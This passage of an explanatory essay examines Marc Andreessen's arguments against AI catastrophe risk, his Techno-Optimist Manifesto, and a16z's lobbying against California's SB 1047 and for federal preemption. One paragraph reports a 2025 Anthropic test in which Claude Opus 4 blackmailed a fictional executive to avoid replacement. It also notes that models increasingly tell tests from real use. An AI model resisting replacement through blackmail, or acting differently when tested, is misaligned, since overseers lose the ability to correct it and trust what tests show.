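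Thompson asked Andreessen about accidents, using the paperclip maximiser as an example. In this thought experiment, somebody tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. The story relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Andreessen thinks this is a fallacy, because an AI clever enough to defeat every human safeguard would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips. He added that chatbots were already very good at moral reasoning.

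But being able to reason about morality is different from acting on it. For example, a con man might do very well in an ethics exam. Thompson also noticed that Andreessen had an orthogonality thesis of his own, since he expected machines to be far more intelligent than people but to have no will or drive. Andreessen replied by comparing the doomers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, and did not explain how his own thesis differed from theirs.

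His two answers are hard to combine. An AI that has only the aims people design into it will not drop a bad aim as it becomes more intelligent, and if greater intelligence does change its aims, it can end up with aims that nobody designed. He could still say that engineers will choose good aims and build them in correctly, but that is a prediction about engineering, which the meaning of "alive" does not support.

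Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, disputed the assumption that builders control what they build. In a passage quoted by Futurist Gerd, he wrote that nobody completely controls every system they make and that a hacker like Andreessen should know it. The people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want a meltdown. The point applies more strongly to modern AI, because developers train a network on a huge amount of data and then test it to find out what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Andreessen responded by blocking Patel on Twitter. He had told Thompson that he blocks people over a single tweet and unblocks anyone who asks, so the block may be weak evidence of what he thought of the argument.

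Andreessen also called the fear unscientific and asked what would falsify it. That was a fair challenge in 2023, when many descriptions of AI catastrophe included few warning signs to look for. When Thompson asked what hypothesis supported his own side, Andreessen pointed out that existing systems were not seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the Earth. He said he would change his mind if an AI started doing devious things of its own accord, such as building its own chip factories or hiring a hitman to kill him. If those are the only signs that count, he may learn he was wrong too late to do much about it.

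Evidence since then shows that an AI system can scheme against the people in charge of it without being alive, though not that AI will kill everyone. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs to stop him from replacing it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any test harder to interpret.

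The rest of Andreessen's answer is about the people who worry. He suggests that inventors who warn about their own work are boasting about its importance, that professional "doomers" say what their employers pay them to say, and that the movement is an apocalyptic cult. He discussed the inventors again in the interview with Thompson, saying that many nuclear physicists had been excellent at physics and terrible at predicting its effects on society. That is a good reason not to take a scientist's word for a social forecast, but it applies to investors too. Jacobs shares Andreessen's conclusion because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that Andreessen had promised to deal with the argument on its merits and then called people names.

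### Speech, jobs, inequality and crime

The second risk on Andreessen's list is that AI will damage society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He admits that every platform must restrict some content. But he thinks that once any restrictions exist, governments and activists always demand more, as he says he saw in the fights over social media. He also thinks AI may become the "control layer" for everything. If a billion people use one company's model to write and look things up, whoever decides what it may say has a great deal of power. But this argument concerns who should decide and does not show that the harms are small. It also applies to a company's private rules as well as a government's.

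He also confuses two debates by treating "AI alignment" as a new name for policing speech. Researchers generally use the term for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. People who worry about extinction worry about alignment in that sense, so his complaint about censorship mostly doesn't address their concern.

On jobs, Andreessen argues that fears of mass unemployment rest on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. In his account, machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and companies hire workers to provide them. He is right that predictions of permanent mass unemployment have failed for centuries. But in the past, displaced workers could move to tasks that machines did badly. Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour and an AI does the same amount of work for $1. She can retrain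 for a job that AI does badly. But if AI can do an hour's worth of any human job for $1, every job she might retrain for will also pay about $1 an hour.

Andreessen replies that prices would fall to almost nothing, so even a tiny income would buy a lot. That may be true of software and films, but it is less clear for housing, which needs land. In his manifesto that October, he added that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment" whatever the technology. Comparative advantage means that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. It suggests that people could still find useful work as long as computing power is limited, but it doesn't guarantee them any minimum pay.

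On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody. His example is Elon Musk, who started Tesla with an expensive sports car, moved on to cheaper cars, and became the richest man in the world. But the example also shows that a product can spread widely while its profits go to very few people. The manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. At that rate, if AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, the public would receive $9.8 trillion and the innovators $200 billion. Most people should welcome that split, but it would still create enormous fortunes, and the percentage might not be the same for AI.

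Andreessen agrees with the fifth fear, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm. His remedies are to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence, for example to protect computer networks or detect biological attacks. Both are sensible, and the second is close to what Vitalik Buterin later proposed. But prosecution does not undo an engineered pandemic, and the threat of it may not deter a terrorist who expects to die. Jacobs wondered who would organise this defence, given how little Andreessen wants the government to interfere. Andreessen says governments should do it in partnership with private companies, so he accepts a large public role as long as it doesn't involve restricting AI.

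Andreessen rules out restricting AI because he says it is only "math and code", and that stopping it would take a world government that watched every computer. That is true of small models, which can run on ordinary machines. But the most capable models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and in the interview with Thompson he described a worldwide shortage of them. He joked that a baby AI desperate to conquer the world couldn't get its order filled by Nvidia. Because these chips are scarce and only a few companies make them, governments can at least try to control them.

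### China as the real danger

Andreessen worries most that China will achieve global dominance in AI. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad through telephone networks, loans and popular apps. He therefore wants the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose."

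A dictatorship with powerful AI is a real danger, and anyone who proposes an American pause has to say what China would do during it. But Andreessen's account of Chinese spying undermines his remedy. When Thompson asked whether open-source models would help China, he answered that China probably got nightly updates from every American laboratory anyway. If so, each American advance speeds up China too, and better security would do more for America's lead than faster research. He could answer that the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely, and that stealing code does not guarantee wide use. He also told Thompson that if limits on chips could keep China five years behind, that would be "fair enough", although he doubted they would work for long.

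Patel thought much of the harm from China building advanced AI first would come from its neglect of alignment. Some of his readers replied that a government obsessed with control has every reason to make AI obey it. But anyone who agrees with Patel assumes that a careless developer could lose control of AI, and American developers could be careless too.

### The manifesto and its enemies

In October 2023 Andreessen turned from AI to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It has 15 parts and about 5,200 words, and Fortune counted 113 uses of "We believe".

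"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" opens with the claim that "We are being lied to" about technology. Andreessen argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He says free markets are the best way to develop it because no central planner knows enough. He expects advances in intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until most goods cost almost nothing and the Earth can support 50 billion people. Much of the economics is conventional. Andreessen says he is not a utopian, but this is hard to square with his proposal to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

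In a late section called "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades under 12 names. "Existential risk" comes first, and the others include "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He treats existential risk as part of this campaign and gives no separate argument against it here.

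But someone can accept some of these ideas and reject others. For example, they can want many more nuclear power stations and still think that AI needs strict limits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to treating such ideas as a package, which he calls the "dial of progress" fallacy. A reader's comment on Slow Boring summarises his objection: people talk as if society had a single dial marked "progress" and could only turn it up or down. Andreessen's best example is nuclear power, where he blames excessive caution for decades of avoidable suffering. Even if he is right, this shows only that caution was a mistake in that case.

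In place of footnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The first three are the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos, bayeslord and the Pessimists Archive. The others include economists such as Adam Smith and Paul Romer, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Critics noticed that the list includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen also adapts Marinetti's line about poetry as a violent assault on the unknown, replacing poetry with technology. But the list is so mixed that it would be unfair to infer a political programme from one name. It also includes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned for years against nuclear weapons because he thought they might end the human race.

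### Is slowing down AI a form of murder?

The manifesto's most notorious claim is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The first half is plausible. If AI finds a cure for a disease a year later than it might have, people will die that year whom the cure could have saved, and nobody will know which people they were. Drug regulators face the same problem, because the victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify than the victims of a delayed one.

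But "murder" normally means killing someone on purpose. If failing to prevent a death were enough, anyone who bought a luxury when the money could have paid for malaria treatment would be a murderer. The accusation would also apply to people who rush a dangerous technology, not only to those who delay a useful one.

It is more useful to compare the numbers of deaths. About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 62 million lives:

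62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0076, or about 0.76% of everyone alive.

Suppose the extra year of safety work reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 1% of 8.2 billion people on average, or 82 million, which is more than the number who would die because of the delay. So a year's delay saves lives on balance, counting only people now alive, if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The exact threshold is slightly lower because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

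The threshold is about ten times higher for a ten-year delay. For a one-year delay, it falls below 0.08 percentage points if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million should therefore oppose any delay, because there is almost no risk to remove. If the risk is 10%, the case for a one-year delay depends on how much of it a year's work could remove.

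This calculation leaves out people who have not been born, and including them would make the case for caution much stronger. It also leaves out the pain and poverty that AI could relieve without saving a life. It counts the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses, although extinction would kill the children too. Above all, it assumes that a delay would make AI safer. A delay that only let less careful developers catch up would lead to more deaths without making AI safer.

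Bostrom has since made a much more careful argument for speed than Andreessen did. In a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die of something. In a simplified example, suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either give them 1,000 healthy years or kill them at once. Building it would increase their average remaining years even if the chance of disaster were 95%, because 5% of 1,000 is 50, which is more than 40.

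But that example compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If people could wait a year, about 0.76% would die and lose their 1,000 years, while everyone else would face better odds. The threshold is the same as before, so even someone who hopes to live 1,000 years should keep waiting while each year of work lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Andreessen's statement that any slowing causes deaths rules out even the brief pause Bostrom favours.

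### How people received the two texts

Many technologists and pro-growth writers liked the manifesto. James Pethokoukis, who had just published a book on similar themes, wrote in Faster, Please! that he had not yet found a word in it he disagreed with. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (Noahpinion, 2023), the economics writer Noah Smith endorsed it, with some reservations, as the kind of enthusiasm people needed after a gloomy decade. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of its roughly 108 statements but objected to accelerating in the face of existential risk from AI. His response suggests that someone can accept most of what Andreessen says about technology and still reject his view of AI risk.

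Much of the press coverage focused on tone. 404 Media put the "murder" line in its headline, and VentureBeat reported that the list of enemies had shocked Silicon Valley. Fortune said that both texts, despite their cheerful titles, were mostly about bashing Andreessen's opponents. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that he spoiled a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation by adding the list. His firm has a written code of ethics, and he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety.

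Andreessen seems to have kept his access to politicians despite the bad reviews. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and had invited him to a forum on AI on 24 October, eight days after the manifesto came out.

Andreessen has not softened his views much since 2023. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV called on people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment, and Andreessen answered with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. His firm reposted a 2023 podcast about the manifesto on New Year's Day 2026. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive, according to the firm's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026). A month later, he said in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) that many of the biggest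 obstacles to progress were regulations and institutions. The title refers to a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

He made a newer argument in a conversation that his firm posted as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). The firm summarises him as saying that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and has eight billion people. Hospitals, schools and governments do adopt new tools slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight. Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse or loss of control, since a criminal with a capable model does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. It would also delay the medical benefits of AI, so fewer people would die as a result of a pause in development.

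## How did venture investors turn these arguments into lobbying?

In December 2023, two months after Andreessen's manifesto, his business partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would start supporting political candidates. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) called the partners "non-partisan, one issue voters". They would back candidates who supported an optimistic future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies", regardless of their other positions.

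Horowitz wanted AI to follow the laws that apply to everyone else, "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are a computer's arithmetic operations, and legislators had begun to use the number needed to train a model as a rough measure of its power. He said that large technology companies wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain, so start-ups needed their own representation.

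Horowitz says that bad rules do harm and benefit big companies, not that AI is harmless. Most of the lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has taken the same approach. If a lobbyist can persuade legislators that a bill is badly written, he can stop it without settling whether AI could kill everyone.

### Had researchers opened the "black box"?

Advocates of safety rules often call AI models "black boxes" because nobody can follow the reasoning behind their answers. In an open letter to President Biden in November 2023, a16z claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm repeated the claim in evidence to a committee of the British House of Lords.

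If that were true, a regulator could inspect a model for dangerous aims or abilities before its developer released it. Otherwise, regulators have to rely mostly on testing how the model behaves, and tests can miss problems.

The statement was false. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, collects his objection and several others. The site belongs to campaigners who think advanced AI could kill everyone, but their case here rests on what other people have said. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who signed the letter to Biden, said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that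 the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not much care about the issue.

Researchers had made some progress, though a clever demonstration from late 2024 explained only one wrong answer in one small model. Many chatbots wrongly said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at a laboratory called Transluce looked inside a small model as it made this mistake and found activity associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly.

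The rest of the House of Lords submission was more defensible. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* said that open-source models free academics from the restrictions of commercial licences, which is true whether or not anyone can read a model's reasoning.

### "Little Tech" and its lobbyists

In July 2024 the two founders named their programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They used "Little Tech" to mean start-ups, as opposed to the established giants, and said that bad government policy was now the biggest threat to start-ups. They also said the firm would stay out of political fights that did not directly concern start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz used the label again in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the federal government, to argue that science policy should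 put start-ups first.

The label is attractive because few politicians want to oppose small businesses. But a16z told a California senator in 2024 that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. Its interests overlap with those of a five-person start-up but are not identical.

The firm reported $1.8 million of federal lobbying for 2024 and $1.49 million for 2025 by late August, according to Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. It was spending slightly more than its own trade association. Lobbyists file these reports every quarter, so the 2025 figure probably covers six months, which would put the firm on pace for about $3 million a year, two-thirds more than in 2024. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, lists payments of at least $1.76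 million to five outside lobbying firms between 2023 and 2025. Adding these payments to the totals a16z reports would probably count some of the money twice. The payments also covered work on cryptocurrency, energy and health care.

These sums are modest by Washington's standards. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company spending the most. Any unusual influence a16z had therefore didn't come from outspending everyone on lobbyists.

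### What SB 1047 required

The investors' biggest fight was in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced it as Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 that May.

The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. In that case the fine-tuning alone had to take at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

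- protect it against theft and be able to shut down any copies under the developer's control;
- write, publish and follow a safety plan, with tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- withhold the model from the public if it did pose such a risk;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

"Critical harm" meant harm on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included comparable damage by an AI system acting with little human supervision. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. It did not require anyone to get a licence.

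Wiener argued that the largest laboratories had already promised to do this kind of testing, and that companies can drop a promise when their leaders change or competition gets tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called the requirements "not onerous". In the version before the committee, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent developing the model, excluding labour.

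### Would developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The claim had a basis in the text, which at that time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. California can imprison people for perjury for up to four years. But perjury means stating something you know to be false, and Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. A developer who foresaw a misuse and swore otherwise might still have faced prison.

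a16z was more careful than Y Combinator about this. The introduction to Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, a published interview with one of the firm's partners, said that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities to the new regulator could lead to jail. This is close to accurate if the word means lying, although many readers would have taken it to include being wrong. The firm's chief legal officer developed the point in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024). Executives would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody could measure, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable disaster. The resulting documents would protect the company and tell the regulator very little. That is a good objection to the perjury clause, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that honest engineers would end up in prison.

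Wiener removed the clause two weeks later. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created no new criminal liability. The version that reached the governor therefore could not have sent anyone to jail for perjury under this clause.

a16z also said that developers would have to "prove" their models couldn't possibly be used for any of the listed dangers. This was simply wrong. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts have applied for centuries.

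### Start-ups and open source

The dispute about start-ups is harder to judge because both sides overstated their case. Wiener wrote that the bill did not apply to start-ups at all. a16z answered that several young companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models. Those companies had not necessarily spent that much on computing for a single model, but a well-funded start-up could have done so, and the bill would then have applied to it.

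When a16z estimated how many models the bill would cover, it used the wrong threshold. It wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm had compared it with the computing used to train Llama, Gemini and GPT-4 from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached that level, so the bill would not yet have covered any of them.

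It also compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. But the bill had a cost test as well as a computing threshold, which weakens the comparison. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and computing prices then halve, the same run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a review of opponents' claims, says that legislators added the cost test for this reason.

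The comparison was a stronger argument against the rule on fine-tuning, which had no dollar minimum when a16z wrote. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million, so the rule did not immediately threaten small companies, though it might have after a few years of falling prices. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which no state agency could lower.

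Opponents had found a real flaw in the bill's treatment of open-source models. A developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so requiring it to be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on releasing models this way. The June text limited this duty to modified or copied versions "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. The committee analysis said open-source developers could "rest easy", but its own summary repeated the ambiguous wording. Brookings concluded that it was unclear whether the "kill switch" complaint misrepresented the bill. The final amendments added the same limit to "a covered model".

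Even the amended bill would have put some pressure on open-source AI. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly showed a lack of reasonable care. Supporters of the bill would say it was meant to have this effect, but the risk of liability would have burdened companies whose business was releasing models openly, including some that a16z had invested in.

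### How the objections spread

Other opponents took up these claims. Fei-Fei Li, a respected AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI. Members of Congress cited her article in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited it in her statement against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's harsh account of the campaign, traces this chain and points out that Li had not mentioned a16z's investment in her new company.

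Not all four opponents had checked the bill's text, but some had reasons of their own. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in a letter that she rarely commented on state bills and had reviewed this one carefully (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Lovely also reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

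Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. More than 100 researchers at leading AI companies supported it, along with Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters, says that opponents published a survey with loaded wording, and that supporters then worked with an opponent on a fairer question and found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. Few respondents can have read the bill, so the result reflects the public's general attitude to AI safety rules more than its view of the details that a16z was disputing.

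### Why Newsom vetoed it

The legislature passed the final version at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than the risks they posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and did so without regard to whether they were used in high-risk settings.

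Newsom's preference for looking at how people use AI is close to a16z's position. But he also complained that the bill left out small models, whereas the investors had spent months arguing that it would catch too many developers. Astral Codex Ten says that it is hard to find anyone who opposed the bill for leaving small models out, and suspects that Newsom was really returning a favor to wealthy friends. Its main suspect is Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who reportedly lobbied against the bill. That is possible, but a donation three years earlier doesn't show why Newsom vetoed the bill. The same article, though scathing about a16z, says that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential.

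Newsom issued the veto the investors wanted, but he said publicly that the danger was real. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve."

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought supporters could use lessons from the defeat to design later bills, and Wiener did. His narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but drops the mandatory testing. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage. The article *California’s newly signed AI law* attributes the move from testing to disclosure to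 a year of intense lobbying. The companies thus delayed regulation by a year and weakened it.

### The investors' best case

The arguments about jail and kill switches got the most attention, but a16z had better ones.

The strongest argument is that uncertainty about what the law requires can deter start-ups. SB 1047 would have made developers hire auditors to check their safety plans when nobody had agreed on how to measure AI safety. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what "reasonable care" means and can survive a lawsuit if they get it wrong. A start-up may avoid the work altogether. The models that nobody builds as a result don't appear in any budget, but they can be a real loss even if no court ever fines anyone.

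Open-source AI also has benefits that a safety rule could destroy. Outsiders can examine an open model for bias or security flaws without asking its owner's permission. A start-up that builds on one doesn't depend on a competitor that might raise prices or cut off access.

a16z's alternative is to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave research and development alone. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, defended this principle in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. It works well for most of the harms that AI causes now. If a bank uses a model to discriminate against borrowers, the bank is easy to find and already has legal duties, and the developer may have had no idea what the bank was doing.

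The principle is much less convincing for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. a16z told Wiener that his bill would add little because federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Andreessen had also proposed relying on existing law in 2023, but prosecution usually comes after the damage. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of terrorists who adapt a powerful open model. A law about misuse would place all the responsibility on the terrorists, who are the least likely to obey it.

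### Fifty sets of rules, or none?

The investors' other good argument is that companies would struggle to comply with a different AI law in every state. If each of the 50 states required its own annual safety report, and each report cost $50,000 to prepare, a start-up with an annual budget of $10 million would spend $2.5 million a year on reports, a quarter of its budget.

This argument is stronger against laws that cover small companies. A rule for every company that offers a chatbot would affect thousands of start-ups. SB 1047 and SB 53 exempt nearly all of them, so 50 copies of either law would mostly burden a few very large developers. States also borrow from one another's laws, and a company can sometimes meet several states' requirements with one document.

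The industry wants preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause. The vote probably overstates how many senators opposed the idea, because few seem to have wanted to defend the moratorium in public once it was going to fail.

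The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a national safety standard. The complaint about 50 sets of rules is a reason to have one set rather than none. A strict federal law should have satisfied a company that wanted only consistency.

Supporters tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed other agencies to identify burdensome state laws and look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and requested proposals for a federal law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

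One of the legal theories behind this approach was already in a16z's 2024 letter to Wiener. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. Under a test from a 1970 Supreme Court case, judges weigh the burden against the local benefits. a16z said that the burden of SB 1047 was "tremendous" and the benefits to California "essentially nil". This argument depends partly on the size of the risk, which the lobbyists had mostly avoided discussing. A court would accept the claim much more readily if it thought that AI catastrophes were fanciful or that existing laws already prevented them, but the benefits of a safety law are hard to call nil if it has even a small chance of preventing mass casualties.

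By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. That April, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) described the patchwork of state rules as still growing, while the industry spent more than ever to stop it.

### Advertisements, influencers and fear of China

The investors and their allies also paid to reach the public. In 2025 a16z and Y Combinator led a coalition called the American Innovators Network. It ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram against AB 1064, a California bill about AI companions for children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The coalition argued that the bill defined a companion so broadly that it would discourage people from making educational tools. AB 1064 was not meant to prevent human extinction, so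 the investors' campaign now extended beyond the fears that Andreessen had mocked in 2023.

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025 for a single national AI policy. Its message is that AI will bring jobs and prosperity, and that conflicting state laws could let China win. The group has also paid social media influencers to promote American AI.

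Influencers have an advantage over ordinary advertising because viewers know that an advertiser wants something from them, but may take an influencer's video as the honest opinion of someone they like. Paying an influencer is like paying a resident in the waste-dump example to say "no danger" whatever her clue showed. Neighbours who don't know about the payment will count her statement as evidence.

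These campaigners ask the public to fear AI less and China more. A foreign rival is much easier to picture than a machine that escapes control.

### Who is trying to capture the regulators?

The campaigners say the other side manipulates people with fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company, which had supported SB 53, was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

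His charge combines two claims about AI safety advocates: that they exaggerate the danger, and that they do it to get rules that hurt their competitors. The second is easier to check by looking at the rules themselves. A company trying to keep out small rivals would want expensive requirements that apply to everyone, but SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although rules that kept out small rivals should have benefited them. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill, gave up about $20 million in AI company shares after critics called them a conflict of interest.

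But a company can benefit in subtler ways. If a law requires what the leading laboratories already do, they have to change little and they gain a reputation for responsibility. The law can still be an obstacle to the next company that grows large enough to challenge them, or to one that releases its models openly.

Anthropic also got SB 1047 changed in developers' favor. At its request, Wiener limited the attorney general to suing only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Brookings thought this greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. This change is the best evidence in the SB 1047 record that an AI company shaped a safety bill to its own advantage. But it doesn't fit Sacks's charge, because it weakened the rules for every developer, including Anthropic's smaller competitors.

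## What is Leading the Future, and what did its money achieve?

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several other investors launched Leading the Future to influence which legislators voters elect. In a press release reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they called it the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry".

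They planned to support friendly Democrats and Republicans in the November 2026 elections. According to Fortune (2025), they would oppose any policy that held back innovation, kept AI's benefits from spreading or helped China towards "global AI superiority", as well as the politicians behind it.

### A plan borrowed from cryptocurrency

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, and made progress on a wider bill that the industry wanted. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the method is to build a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes,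 and give money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

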